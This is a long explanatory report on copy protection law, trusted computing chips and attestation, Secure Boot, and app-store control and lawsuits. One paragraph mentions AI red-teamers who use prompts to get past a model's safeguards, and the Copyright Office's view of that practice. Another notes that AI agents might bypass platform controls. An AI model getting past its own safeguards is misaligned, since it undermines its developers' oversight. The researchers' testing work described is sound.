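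Sony BMG's discs are a clearer case. Halderman and Felten found that the discs' copying rules only loosely followed copyright law. The software let customers burn three copies for friends, which a label could object to, but did not let them transfer songs to their own iPods, which was legal. Sony sold music players that competed with the iPod, and Halderman and Felten noted that this gave Sony BMG a reason to weaken Apple. Sony BMG publicly blamed Apple for refusing to cooperate, and Apple had declined to open its DRM to others. So many customers wanted to use iPods that Sony BMG eventually sent them instructions for bypassing its own protection.

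### Printer cartridges and garage doors

Two manufacturers tried to use section 1201 against rivals whose products had nothing to do with copying music or films. Lexmark sold discounted toner cartridges on condition that buyers return them to Lexmark when empty. A chip on each cartridge exchanged a code with the printer, which refused cartridges that failed this check. Static Control Components made a chip that passed the check, which let other companies refill and resell the cartridges. Lexmark argued that Static Control's chip unlawfully bypassed a control on access to copyrighted software in the printer and the cartridge, and in 2003 a trial court ordered Static Control to stop selling it.

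The federal appeals court in Cincinnati lifted that order in October 2004. Anyone who owned a Lexmark printer could read the printer's program from its memory, so the code exchange did not control access to the program. The court compared the exchange to a lock on the back door of a house whose front door is open. The short program on the cartridge was probably too functional for copyright to protect. One judge wanted to go further and stop companies from using section 1201 to create monopolies in replacement parts.

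Chamberlain made garage door openers whose remote controls sent a different code each time. Skylink sold a universal remote that could open the same doors, and Chamberlain sued under section 1201. The Federal Circuit, an appeals court, ruled for Skylink in August 2004. Homeowners had bought the opener along with the software inside it and were entitled to use both. The court held that section 1201 forbids only access that is reasonably related to the rights copyright protects. Otherwise, any manufacturer could put a small amount of copyrighted code behind a trivial lock and bar its customers from using a competitor's parts.

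Together the rulings made it hard for manufacturers to use section 1201 to tie spare parts to a product, but did not require them to make their products work with rivals' parts. Lexmark and Chamberlain could still design better locks. The Federal Circuit had required a link to copyright infringement, but in 2010 the appeals court for the western states rejected that requirement in a case about software that played the online game *World of Warcraft* for its user. An AI agent that gets past a platform's controls to act for its user could face a similar claim.

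### What happened when EMI removed DRM

In April 2007 EMI became the first of the four major record companies to announce that it would drop DRM from its whole digital catalogue. The other three followed completely only in April 2009. Zhang used the two-year gap to estimate how DRM affected sales. She drew artists at random from the major labels' rosters and collected monthly US sales for 5,864 albums by 634 of them, all released before the change. She then compared how EMI's online sales changed after April 2007 with how the other labels' sales changed over the same period. In simplified form, her model is:

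log(online sales + 1) = β × (EMI album, after April 2007) + album effect + month effect + controls

The album effect accounts for lasting differences between albums, and the month effect accounts for changes that affect all albums at once. The controls include each album's sales in physical shops. The effect of removing DRM is e^β − 1. Zhang's main estimate of β was 0.099, which implies a rise of about 10 percent. EMI's former head of digital operations gave her a similar figure from memory.

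The gains went to albums that had sold poorly:

| Album's sales in its first three years | Estimated change in online sales |
|---|---|
| Over 1 million | −8%, not statistically significant |
| 100,000 to 1 million | −1%, not statistically significant |
| Under 100,000 | +24% |
| Under 25,000 | +30% |

Zhang's explanation is that people discover obscure music when friends share it, whereas they already know the hits. To test this, she looked at artists who had recorded for both EMI and other labels. Their least popular albums on the other labels sold more after EMI's change, even though those albums still had DRM. This supports her explanation, since the albums had not become more convenient to use. However, the same artists' mid-selling albums on other labels sold about 19 percent less, which discovery does not easily explain.

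For the biggest hits, the estimated effect of removing DRM ranges from a loss of about a third of sales to a gain of almost a quarter, so the study cannot show that DRM was useless for the music that pirates wanted most. Zhang had no data on piracy. Only EMI changed its policy in 2007, so the effect of removing DRM is hard to separate from anything else happening at the company. Apple also sold EMI's DRM-free songs at a higher sound quality, and the other labels began selling some DRM-free music through Amazon that autumn. Zhang cautions against applying the result to books, films or games, which people take longer to consume and discover in other ways. The labels that wrote the rules had insisted for years that their business needed DRM, but EMI appears to have sold more music after becoming the first of them to remove it.

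### Encrypted Media Extensions

Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) is a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard that lets web pages play encrypted video. When a browser encounters an encrypted file, it calls on a decryption module, such as Google's Widevine, which produces a licence request. The page forwards the request to the video company's server, which returns a key and the rules for using it. EME standardises these exchanges but lets each module's maker decide how the module works internally.

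Supporters argued that studios would demand DRM in any case. Until then, viewers had relied on plug-ins such as Flash and Silverlight, and a browser could confine a small module more safely than a large plug-in. Critics objected that millions of people would have software on their computers that researchers could not examine without legal risk.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group and W3C member, proposed a compromise in 2016. Companies that took part in the work would sign a covenant promising not to use section 1201 or similar foreign laws against people who bypassed EME for otherwise lawful purposes, such as finding security flaws or adapting video for disabled viewers. They could still sue for copyright infringement. The members did not agree on the covenant, and the W3C's leaders declined to make it a condition of the standard. EFF forced a vote, and 108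 members voted to publish EME without the covenant, 57 voted against publishing and 20 abstained. The W3C published the standard in September 2017, and EFF resigned the same day.

The covenant would have left the DRM in place and removed only the extra legal power that came with it, so its defeat suggests that some companies valued that power for more than stopping piracy. The makers of the DRM modules also gained a say over who can build a useful browser. In 2019 the developer Samuel Maddock reported that Google had refused to license Widevine for his open-source browser after he had waited four months.

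### The missing exit and the exemptions in 2026

People who can get around a rule limit how bad it can become. Sony BMG's customers could defeat its copy protection by holding down the Shift key while inserting a disc, and the company had to take their wish to use iPods seriously. A ban on bypassing protection removes that option for anyone who obeys the law, and a ban on bypass tools removes it for nearly everyone without technical skill. Both bans give whoever writes the rules less reason to listen to complaints.

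Other pressures can still lead companies to drop copy protection, as when the record labels gave up DRM on downloads while section 1201 was fully in force. But their customers could buy the same songs on unprotected CDs or find them free online, and Apple, which according to Zhang had more than 80 percent of online music sales, negotiated the final change. Someone whose phone has a built-in mediation layer can't buy the same phone without it.

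The exemptions restore some of users' ability to leave a mediation layer. Those in force in 2026 cover, among other things, security research, many kinds of repair, and unlocking a smartphone to install software its maker has not approved. The smartphone exemption could let a user install an AI agent that her phone's maker has not approved, though she might have to write the unlocking tool herself. In October 2026 the Register of Copyrights said she intended to recommend renewing every existing exemption until 2030 except the one for medical device repair, which drew enough opposition to need a full review (U.S. Copyright Office, *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). A month earlier, a federal appeals court had upheld that exemption against a challenge by manufacturers (Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center, *Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance v. Library of Congress*,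 2026). Comments on it and on proposed new exemptions are open until March 2027.

In the 2024 round, researchers who test AI systems asked for their own exemption so they could study biased and otherwise harmful outputs without fear of section 1201, but they did not get one. The Register acknowledged the value of the work but found that the obstacles came from the companies' control over their online platforms, which an exemption would not change. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomed part of her reasoning, because she also concluded that using prompts to get past a model's safeguards does not by itself violate section 1201. But a company that runs the check on its own servers can still close the account of a researcher who does so, without any help from the law.

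## Trusted computing and the dispute over who controls the owner's machine, 1999 to 2026

Trusted computing is a group of hardware features that can show which software a computer has started. A small chip keeps a record of that software, and a company at the other end of a connection can ask for a signed copy. Without such a record, a music store that relied on copy protection could not tell whether a customer had altered the player on her own computer. The same record can show an owner that a virus has changed her machine.

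The chip lets a company serve only customers whose machines run an unaltered mediation layer. A customer who removes the layer then loses the service, even where the law allows its removal. The chip itself is not a mediation layer, because it does not allow or refuse programs' actions.

### How the chip works

The chip is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Osborn and Challener (2013), in *Trusted Platform Module Evolution*, describe it as a passive device that only answers commands from software, and that its designers wanted to add no more than a dollar to the price of a PC. It contains a cryptographic engine and a set of registers, which start at a fixed value when the machine powers on. Software cannot write a value of its choice into these registers. It can only "extend" them:

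new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

H is a hash function, which turns any input into a short, fixed-length number, and ‖ joins two values end to end. The measurement is the hash of a program's code, so changing one character of the code changes the measurement. Lecture slides from Stanford explain that each program in the start-up sequence measures the next one and extends a register with the result before running that program.

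For example, a machine might start three programs: its firmware, a boot loader and the operating system kernel. Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so the measurements here have three digits and H is a toy rule that multiplies the old value by 7, adds the measurement and keeps the last three digits.

| Program | Measurement | Register, normal start | Register, altered loader |
|---|---|---|---|
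| (power on) | | 000 | 000 |
| Firmware | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Boot loader | 345 (altered: 346) | 185 | 186 |
| Kernel | 678 | 973 | 980 |

The altered loader still runs, but the firmware measured it first, so the loader cannot remove its own entry. Under the toy rule, it could hide the change by reporting a false measurement of 671 for the kernel, which would bring the register back to 973. With a sound hash function, it could not feasibly find such a number. The weak point is the firmware's first piece of code, which no earlier program measures, so the manufacturer has to protect it against overwriting.

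Sealing uses the register to protect data. Software encrypts a key so that the chip will release it only when the register holds a chosen value, here 973. Microsoft's BitLocker does this with the key to a PC's disk, so malware that changes the boot loader cannot get the disk decrypted. A legitimate update to the loader also changes the register, so BitLocker has to prepare for the new value or ask the owner for a recovery key.

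Remote attestation proves the register's value to somebody else:

1. A server sends the computer a random number.
2. The chip hashes the number together with its register values and signs the result with a special identity key.
3. The server checks the signature and compares the values with those it accepts.

The random number prevents a computer from replaying an old answer. An employer can use attestation to keep altered laptops off its network. A stranger's server also needs evidence that the identity key belongs to a real chip. The manufacturer can supply that evidence by recording a permanent key for each chip it makes. Because the permanent key could identify the machine everywhere, the designers let owners switch it off or use an intermediary that certifies separate identities.

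### The industry alliance and Palladium

Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft founded the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance in October 1999. Their press release, which Metzger (1999) forwarded as *Trusted Computing Platform Alliance Invites Companies to Join*, presented the project as a way to make online business safer and promised owners "complete control" over the information on their machines. The alliance had about 200 members by April 2003. That month, a smaller group of companies including Microsoft and Intel started a successor to take over its specifications, as Fisher (2003) reported in *Trusted Computing Group Forms*.

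Microsoft had a larger plan, which it made public in mid-2002 under the code name Palladium. In an interview that Microsoft (2002) published, the manager in charge said it had begun about four years earlier among employees who were trying to protect online films. Palladium would create a protected area inside Windows while ordinary programs ran as before. Schoen (2003), in *Trusted Computing*, a report for the EFF, describes its four parts:

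- memory that other programs, and even the operating system, cannot read
- a protected path from the keyboard to a program and from the program to the screen
- sealed storage
- remote attestation

In January 2003 Microsoft renamed the project the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base.

### Anderson on the cost of switching

The best-known critic was Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security engineer (not the Anderson who wrote the 1972 Air Force study). In the August 2003 version of his widely translated *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (Anderson, 2003), he argued that whoever controlled the infrastructure would gain enormous power, as if everyone had to use the same bank, accountant and lawyer. He expected censorship to spread in steps. A police force would obtain an order to delete an indecent picture of a child from every machine, then people suing for libel would seek similar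 orders, and eventually a dictator's police would erase everything a dissident had written.

Anderson made a more exact economic argument in *Cryptography and Competition Policy*. It started from the result that, in industries that lock in their customers, a software company's customers are worth roughly what it would cost them all to leave. In an example with invented figures, a law firm of 200 people uses Microsoft Office and could move to a free rival of equal quality. Retraining would cost $60,000, installation $20,000 and converting old files $40,000, so the switching cost *S* is $120,000. Let *V* be the present value of everything the firm will pay for Office if it stays.

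- If *V* > *S*, the firm saves money by leaving.
- If *V* < *S*, Microsoft can raise its price without losing the firm.

The price therefore settles where *V* roughly equals *S*. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a perpetual yearly payment of *a* is worth *a*/0.10 today. Microsoft can then charge 0.10 × $120,000 = $12,000 a year, or $60 a person.

If a thousand clients have sent the firm documents sealed to Microsoft's software, the firm must ask each of them for permission to move the documents, which takes $120 of staff time per client. This adds $120,000, so *S* doubles to $240,000 and the price Microsoft can charge doubles to $120 a person, even though Office has not improved. Anderson concluded that making it twice as hard to switch should double the value of Microsoft's software business. Some clients would also refuse permission, and the firm would then have to keep the old system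 running however much it spent on the new one.

The calculation leaves out competition for new customers. Anderson himself cited the economist Hal Varian's point that if several companies compete to sell printers, expensive cartridges lead to cheaper printers, and the buyer may lose little. Varian thought this would not protect buyers in concentrated markets such as operating systems. An unsigned reply to Schoen, *EFF Report on Trusted Computing* (2003), argued that buyers can take lock-in into account, much as holidaymakers accept that they will have to eat at local restaurants. That doesn't answer the law-firm example, where clients choose to seal the documents and the firm bears the cost.

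### Stallman and Schoen

Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, objected on principle. In *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, he called trusted computing "treacherous computing" because companies would control the machine instead of its owner. He warned that programs would regularly download new rules and apply them to work the user had already done. He imagined a manager who orders something illegal by email, and a reporter who cannot read the message because her computer will not decrypt it. Stallman accepted much of what supporters said about the benefits, but considered those benefits minor beside the loss of freedom.

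Schoen, the EFF's staff technologist, accepted far more of the design. He rejected the common claim that it would stop unapproved programs from running, and he thought all four features could improve security. He objected to attestation that the owner could not falsify. At the time, some banks required Microsoft's browser, and customers with other browsers set them to identify as Microsoft's. The Samba project had worked out how Windows file servers communicate and built a free replacement. With reliable attestation, a bank could turn away other browsers and Microsoft could lock out Samba.

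The designers said the system was voluntary because owners could decline to attest. Schoen replied that refusal would mean little once important services required attestation. He instead proposed an "owner override" that would let a person physically present at the machine make it produce an attestation describing whatever software she chose. A virus could not do this, so attestation would still reveal changes made without the owner's knowledge. An employer, as the owner of its staff's computers, would keep control of them. Schoen conceded that the override would rule out some uses, such as catching players who cheat in online games, or sending data to a stranger's computer while controlling what happens to it there.

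### The designers' replies

David Safford, who worked on the chip at IBM, complained that critics had confused it with Palladium and with copy protection. Safford (2002), in *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA*, pointed out that the chip executes nothing and that its specification contains no list of approved programs. Owners could turn it off. It protected keys against malicious software, but its designers had not tried to protect them against an owner with laboratory equipment, as strong copy protection would require. IBM had never recorded the permanent keys that outside parties would need for attestation, because no customer had asked. Anderson's revised FAQ also called the chip passive, but attributed this to a design change.

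Safford was right about the chip, but he left the defense of Palladium to others, and most of the critics' fears concerned software that other companies would build on top of the chip. Anderson noted that Microsoft had by then disclaimed any central list and left each seller to decide which machines to accept. This divided the decisions among sellers but still gave the owner no say. A company offering a Linux version might have had to seek separate approval from many film studios and software makers.

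A more basic objection to owner override, put most bluntly in the unsigned reply, was that an attestation the owner can falsify is useless to the distant party, so Schoen might as well have asked for attestation to be removed. This is correct when the distant party has reason to distrust the owner. A game company trying to catch cheats learns nothing from a report that a cheat can edit. But a bank that wants to warn an honest customer about a virus still benefits, because the customer has no reason to falsify the report. The bank gets no help against a thief who logs in from their own computer with a stolen password.

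In *Owner Override*, the legal scholar Stefan Bechtold (2003) argued that override would not fully prevent lock-in, because a company could create it without attestation by using sealed storage to hide a secret that only its own program could reach. Override would also disable every service that has to guard against dishonest users, and laws against bypassing copy protection might forbid it. Bechtold proposed keeping attestation truthful and regulating how companies use it. Companies could reject a customer's software for security reasons, but not if it was as secure as their own. He acknowledged that a company could easily present a commercial reason as a security reason.

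The companies resisted override, as Schoen reported in *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, and the specification never included it.

### Palladium's end and the chip's ordinary uses

Directions on Microsoft's *Secure PC Effort Continues* (2003) warned that hardware makers might refuse to redesign processors and other parts for Microsoft's NGSCB (formerly Palladium) because demand for it was uncertain. In May 2004 Microsoft officials said they had shelved the project because partners would not rewrite their applications for it (Tom's Hardware, *Microsoft shelves security project NGSCB*). A product manager then told a hardware conference that it was "alive and kicking" (eWeek, *Microsoft: Palladium Is Still Alive and Kicking*). By April 2005 only a secure start-up feature and disk encryption remained in the plans for the next Windows. *Microsoft: 'Trusted Windows' still coming, trust us* (2005)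 attributed this to customers' reluctance to rewrite applications.

Anderson had given this explanation in his own paper. He wrote that mandatory access controls, which bind even a file's owner, block more good than harm and force organisations to rewrite most of their applications. He doubted that companies would gain much from most of what Palladium offered, though he still thought that software makers' desire for lock-in might make it unstoppable. But the makers could not get lock-in without first persuading customers to accept the inconvenience.

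The TPM survived in more modest roles. Windows Vista used it for BitLocker disk encryption, later versions of Windows used it to protect log-in keys, and Windows 11 has officially required one since 2021. Anderson had predicted that someone could read data from the wires between the chip and the processor, and Safford had replied that private keys never leave the chip unencrypted. Both were right, because BitLocker's disk key, unlike the private keys Safford described, travels along those wires on many laptops. In 2024 a researcher read one in under a minute with about $10 of equipment. Manufacturers had by then begun moving the TPM's functions into the processor, as Anderson had also predicted.

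Attestation between strangers' PCs hardly developed, partly because PCs have so many legitimate configurations. With 20 versions of the firmware, 10 boot loaders and 50 kernels, a server would have to recognise 20 × 10 × 50 = 10,000 final register values, and every update would add more. The unsigned reply had correctly predicted a late arrival for attestation, which needs a worldwide system of certificates. In a 2015 postscript, Stallman called the TPM a total failure for enforcing copy protection and saw no immediate reason to keep it out of computers.

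### Secure Boot and Microsoft's keys

The dispute returned with Secure Boot, which Microsoft introduced on Windows 8 machines in 2012. The firmware checks the boot loader's digital signature against a list of keys and refuses to run a loader that fails. The choice of keys matters much more here than with the TPM's measurements, because those only record what has started, whereas Secure Boot prevents some programs from starting. Cory Doctorow's *The coming civil war over general purpose computing* (Boing Boing, 2012) contrasted "lockdown", in which the machine comes with keys somebody else has chosen, with "certainty", in which the owner chooses the keys and learns whether her software matches them.

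PC makers installed Microsoft's keys, so Linux distributors needed Microsoft's cooperation to run on new machines without asking users to change the firmware settings. They adopted the shim, a small program that Microsoft signs and that checks the rest of the system against the distributor's own key. A person at the keyboard can also add her own key. On PCs with Intel-type processors, Microsoft's Windows 8 rules also required makers to let owners turn Secure Boot off. These options gave owners much of the freedom Schoen wanted, but owners still could not hide their choice because the TPM records what they run.

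Microsoft applied the opposite rule to tablets with ARM processors, which ran Windows RT. Their makers had to prevent owners from turning Secure Boot off, and the tablets ran only Microsoft's operating system, its own desktop programs and apps from its store. They sold badly, and in July 2013 Microsoft wrote off $900 million on its own model, the Surface RT. In 2016 two researchers showed that a leaked Microsoft testing policy could disable the Secure Boot check. Owners could use it to install other systems, but attackers could use it too, and Microsoft tried to revoke it. Support for Windows RT ended in January 2023, leaving owners without security updates or an approved replacement system. The tablets failed in a market where buyers could choose an ordinary laptop instead, so their failure is weak evidence about phones, where most of the alternatives are locked too.

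On ordinary PCs, Microsoft's control has caused trouble mainly through maintenance. In August 2024 a Windows update that blocked old, vulnerable Linux loaders stopped Linux from starting on some machines that had both systems, although Microsoft had meant to exclude such machines. Then Microsoft's original certificates, which date from 2011, began to expire. Two expired in June 2026, including the one for other companies' loaders, and the one for Windows' own loader expired in October. Machines keep working after those dates because firmware generally ignores a certificate's expiry when it checks a loader. But a PC without the 2023 replacements cannot accept new security fixes for its boot software, and it may reject a new Linux loader that carries only the new signature. Some older machines need a firmware update that their manufacturer may no longer provide.

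### Play Integrity

Attestation became routine on Android phones through Google's SafetyNet and its successor, Play Integrity. A bank's app requests a verdict from Google's software on the phone and passes it to the bank's server, which decides whether to continue. The verdict covers whether the phone is a Google-certified model, whether its system is unmodified and whether the app is the version that Google's store distributes. Relying on this verdict spares the bank from having to recognise thousands of register values, the problem that held attestation back on PCs, but it also lets Google decide which systems count as genuine.

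By 2022, these checks had made some bank apps unusable on GrapheneOS, a modified version of Android. Stallman noted this in a further postscript and said that the threat he had described in 2002 had become "terrifyingly real". GrapheneOS's developers, who focus on security, complain that Google's ordinary verdict has accepted certified phones that had gone years without security updates. Since May 2025, Google's strictest verdict has required a recent update on newer versions of Android, which addresses part of the complaint. A bank can also use Android's underlying hardware attestation to recognise GrapheneOS directly, and a few apps do.

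Bechtold's distinction fits this case. A bank has good reason to refuse a phone that malware may have altered. If it accepts a certified phone with old security holes and refuses an up-to-date GrapheneOS phone, security is a poor explanation for its policy. The bank may only be choosing the check that is easiest to install, but the check still locks out GrapheneOS users and benefits Google, whether or not Google intended this.

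### Web Environment Integrity

In 2023 four Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity, a similar check for websites. A site would ask the browser for a token, and an outside attester, such as Google's own service on Android, would examine the device and sign a statement about it. The engineers wanted to help sites detect bots, fake advertising views and cheating in games. They recognised that sites might use the token to exclude unfamiliar browsers, so they suggested a "holdback", in which the attester would give no answer to a small random share of requests. A site that turned away everyone without a token would then lose some ordinary customers too.

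The holdback was an ingenious alternative to owner override because it discouraged sites from excluding users while keeping each statement truthful. But it depended on attesters continuing to withhold some answers, and sites fighting fraud would want an answer every time. Mozilla, Brave and Vivaldi, which make competing browsers, opposed the proposal. Google abandoned it that November in favour of a narrower check for media players inside Android apps. Apple had released a comparable system, Private Access Tokens, in 2022 with much less controversy. Its tokens mainly let people skip the puzzles that sites use to detect bots.

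### Which predictions came true

| Prediction | Outcome by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Turning the technology off would be "simply intolerable" by 2008 (Anderson) | Wrong for PCs; largely right for some banking apps on phones |
| Office documents sealed to one company's programs (Anderson, Stallman) | Did not become normal practice |
| Courts and governments deleting files through the chip (Anderson, Stallman) | No known case |
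| Free operating systems shut out (Stallman) | Linux runs on most PCs, usually with Microsoft's signature; modified Android loses some apps |
| Services rejecting unapproved software (Schoen) | Wrong for most websites; right for many phone apps and some PC games |

The critics were most wrong about the PC and about timing. They expected Microsoft to be powerful enough to bring the technology into general use, but the technology required other companies to rewrite their software and gave most customers little in return. They also wrongly expected lock-in and remote deletion to require the chip. Companies that keep customers' files on their own servers can delete them or make them hard to move without attestation, and Amazon removed Orwell's novels from Kindles without Palladium.

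Schoen's prediction has held up best because he identified both the feature that would cause trouble and the party that would use it. Attestation spread where one company could certify nearly all the devices and where providers of services people needed were willing to require it. PC games met the second condition in 2025, when new titles in the *Battlefield* and *Call of Duty* series began to require Secure Boot and a TPM to keep out cheats. Many players wanted this, so owner override would have had a real drawback. Phones meet both conditions, so a bank that wanted to deal only with AI agents running under the phone maker's mediation layer would already have most of the technology to enforce that restriction.

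## App stores, their owners' rules and the lawsuits over them, 2008 to 2026

Attestation lets a bank check which software a phone is running. An app store's owner has more power, because it can decide which software gets onto the phone at all. Apple tied that power to a payment system through which it takes a share of developers' sales. In most of the lawsuits since, the two sides have disagreed about which store rules protect users and which protect the owner's income.

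### How the iPhone's store became a compulsory check

The first iPhones, which went on sale in June 2007, ran only web pages and Apple's own programs. Apple opened the App Store to other developers in July 2008. A developer pays $99 a year for a certificate and signs each app with it, and the iPhone runs only programs whose signatures trace back to Apple. Apple uses automated tests and human reviewers to check each app and every update against its guidelines before release. An installed app runs in its own compartment and needs the user's permission to read her location or use the camera.

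Signing makes the other controls compulsory. An app that Apple rejects has no valid signature, so it won't start, even if the phone's owner wants to run it. Apple makes exceptions for developers who test apps on their own phones and for companies that give apps to their staff.

Apple took a 30 percent commission on paid apps from the start. It later extended the commission to digital goods sold inside apps and required developers to use its payment system for those sales. Since 2021 developers who earn up to $1 million a year have paid 15 percent. Apple also forbade apps to tell users that they could buy the same thing for less on the web, a restriction lawyers call an anti-steering rule. A phone could block malware without these payment rules, so the security argument for them is less direct than the argument for code signing and app review.

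Removing an app from the store normally leaves existing copies on people's phones, but Apple can disable those too. Steve Jobs, then its chief executive, confirmed in August 2008 that Apple could do this remotely and said it would be irresponsible not to have that ability. In January 2019 Apple revoked the certificate that Facebook used for its employees' apps, because Facebook had broken the rules by also using it to give the public an app that monitored their phone use. The revocation also stopped Facebook's ordinary internal apps for about a day. Google deleted malicious apps from people's Android phones in March 2011. Governments have since asked store owners to remove apps for their own reasons.

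### Zittrain's warning

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor, published *The Future of the Internet and How to Stop It* in the spring of 2008, a few months before the App Store opened. He called the PC "generative" because anyone could write a program for it and anyone else could run that program without asking the manufacturer. The same openness let in viruses, and Zittrain expected fear of them to drive people towards "tethered appliances", devices the maker can keep changing after the sale.

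Zittrain worried about what courts and governments would do with devices that companies could control remotely. In 2006 a Texas judge had ordered the satellite company EchoStar to switch off video recorders in customers' homes because they infringed a patent held by TiVo. An appeals court suspended the order, but EchoStar could have carried it out, which would have been impossible with ordinary video recorders. One remedy he proposed was a computer with two separate halves, a "green" one for valuable data and a "red" one for trying out unknown software.

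Zittrain was too pessimistic about invention. Outside developers have written millions of apps for the iPhone, though each needed Apple's permission. He was more accurate in predicting that people would accept control for the sake of security, and Android, the more open of the two phone systems, has recently moved in that direction.

### Android's other sources and the verification rule

Android has always let people install apps from outside Google's store, Google Play, once they change a setting and accept a warning. This is called sideloading. Many phones also come with the manufacturer's own store. Google's software scans apps from every source for malware.

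In August 2025 Google announced that developers would have to prove their identity to it even if they never used Google Play. Google (2025) first planned to apply the rule from September 2026 to every app installed in four countries on certified devices, which are those that ship with Google's own apps and services. It then narrowed the first stage. According to Google's *Android developer verification*, the check has applied since 30 September 2026 only to apps from participating stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. In *Android developer verification will reach every install source*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that the rule will go global in January 2027, starting with seven distributors that include Samsung and Xiaomi, and will reach every source of apps over several months. Google says registered apps already account for more than 99 percent of installs.

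Developers register each app along with their identity. Students and hobbyists can skip the fee and the government ID if they share an app with no more than 50 devices. A user who wants an unregistered app has to go through what Google calls an advanced flow, which Simons (2026), in *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January*, sets out:

1. Find the option in the phone's developer settings and turn it on.
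2. Unlock the phone again and confirm that nobody is applying pressure.
3. Restart the phone and wait 24 hours.
4. Return to the setting and allow unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely.

This is an owner override with a built-in delay. Scammers often stay on the phone while they talk a victim through installing a malicious app. A restart ends the call, and a day's wait gives the victim time to think or ask somebody. The delay is a minor inconvenience for an experienced user, who can choose "indefinitely" the first time. It could do much more harm to a small developer, because few new customers will wait a day for an app they have just heard of.

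F-Droid, a catalogue of free software, said in 2025 that Google's developer registration rule threatened its existence, because it could not force volunteer developers to register or register their apps in its own name. Google has since published a guide for such catalogues. The rule does not affect LineageOS, a modified version of Android that ships without Google's services. Sharma (2026), in *There's one group of Android users Google's new sideloading rules won't affect*, reports that LineageOS's developers refuse to adopt the rule. LineageOS users may still lose some banking apps, as GrapheneOS users have.

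Verification makes it harder for a criminal whom Google has banned to come back under a new name. It also gives Google some control over developers in stores it doesn't own. A developer who loses verified status by mistake would lose the normal route to users in all those stores at once.

### Malware figures and who produced them

Several organisations have compared official app stores with other sources of apps. Google has published figures on Android. *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2020) used data on 12 million Android devices from the security company NortonLifeLock. Apple's 2021 paper against sideloading relied on figures from the network equipment maker Nokia.

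| Producer | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google, for 2018 | Android phones with a harmful app | 0.08% of those that used only Google Play; 0.68% of those that also used other sources |
| Google, 2025 | Malware from internet sideloading and on Google Play | More than 50 times as much from sideloading |
| Kotzias and colleagues | Where installs came from | Google Play: 87% of all installs, 67% of unwanted ones. Other app markets: 5.7% and just over 10% |
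| Nokia, cited by Apple | Infections on Android phones and iPhones | 15 to 47 times as many on Android |

Google later put the sideloading figure at 90 times, according to a summary in daily.dev's *Android developer verification*.

All of these favour the official stores, but by very different margins. By Google's 2018 figures, the risk was about 8.5 times as high for phones that used other sources. By Kotzias and colleagues' figures, an install from another app market was about 2.3 times as likely to be unwanted as one from Google Play, calculated as (10 ÷ 5.7) ÷ (67 ÷ 87). Part of the gap comes from what each counted. An organised app market is safer than a link in a text message, and "unwanted" apps include aggressive advertising as well as malware. People who sideload may also take more risks in general, such as looking for pirated games, so making them use one store would not necessarily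 bring their risk down to everyone else's.

Nokia's comparison is the least useful for judging app review because Android phones and iPhones differ in many other ways, including how long they receive security updates.

Apple reported that in 2024 it reviewed about 7.7 million submissions and rejected 1.9 million. Most rejections were for reasons other than malware, such as crashing, copying other apps or breaking Apple's payment rules. According to evidence in the Epic case, described below, about 500 reviewers handled 100,000 submissions a week. That is 40 a day for each reviewer, or about 12 minutes per app.

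Some bad apps get through review. In 2015 Chinese developers built apps using a copy of Apple's programming tools that they didn't know had been tampered with, and Apple's internal emails later showed that 128 million people had downloaded the infected apps. The Washington Post found in 2021 that nearly 2 percent of the App Store's 1,000 highest-earning apps were scams. In 2025 the security company Kaspersky found apps in both Apple's and Google's stores that searched users' photos for the passwords to cryptocurrency wallets. Review is also a poor defence against an app that changes after approval.

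### Security rules that also struck rivals

In September 2018, Apple released Screen Time, a free tool that lets parents limit their children's iPhone use. In April 2019, the New York Times reported that Apple had removed or restricted at least 11 of the 17 most downloaded apps that did similar things over the previous year. Some developers who had sold these apps for years lost most of their income.

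Apple replied that the apps had used mobile device management, a technology meant for employers that gives an outsider extensive control over a phone. Using it in these apps could expose a child's location, browsing history and email accounts to the app's maker or to a hacker. Apple said it had begun looking into this use in 2017, before Screen Time existed, and had given developers 30 days to change their apps. It denied that competition was a factor.

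The danger was real, but Apple had repeatedly approved these apps while knowing how they worked. In June 2019 it changed its guidelines to allow the technology for parental controls, provided that developers did not sell or share the data. Apple could have adopted that rule, which dealt with the main privacy risk, a year earlier. In 2020 Russia's competition authority, acting on a complaint by Kaspersky, ruled that Apple had abused its position. In 2021 Apple added a safer way for outside apps to set limits. None of this proves that Apple acted to protect Screen Time, but the delay in finding a narrower rule harmed its rivals and not Apple itself.

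France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million in March 2025 over the prompt that asks iPhone users whether an app may track them. The authority objected that other companies had to obtain consent twice while Apple held its own apps to an easier standard, though it did not object to the prompt's aim.

In the EU, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which puts special duties on large platforms designated as "gatekeepers", has required Apple since March 2024 to allow other app stores on iPhones. Apple still checks every app from those stores for malware, fraud and threats to privacy through notarization, a shorter review than the App Store's. In July 2024 Apple twice refused to notarize a store from Epic Games, saying that some of its buttons and labels looked too much like those in the App Store. Apple approved the store after Epic protested publicly, but told Epic to change the buttons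 and labels later. Apple was using a security check to decide how a competing store could look, although its objection had some basis, since copied buttons can mislead people.

### Epic v. Apple

Epic, which makes the game *Fortnite*, had been fighting Apple's and Google's payment rules since August 2020. It hid its own payment option in an update and switched it on after Apple had approved the app. Both companies removed *Fortnite* from their stores within hours, and Epic sued them.

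Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers decided Epic's case against Apple in September 2021. She found that Apple had more than 55 percent of the market for mobile game transactions and very high profits, but that Epic had not proved a monopoly. She accepted that keeping all apps in one reviewed store made iPhones somewhat safer, mainly by protecting people from being tricked into installing harmful software. But she doubted the testimony of Apple's software chief that Macs, which can run notarized programs from any website, had an unacceptable malware problem.

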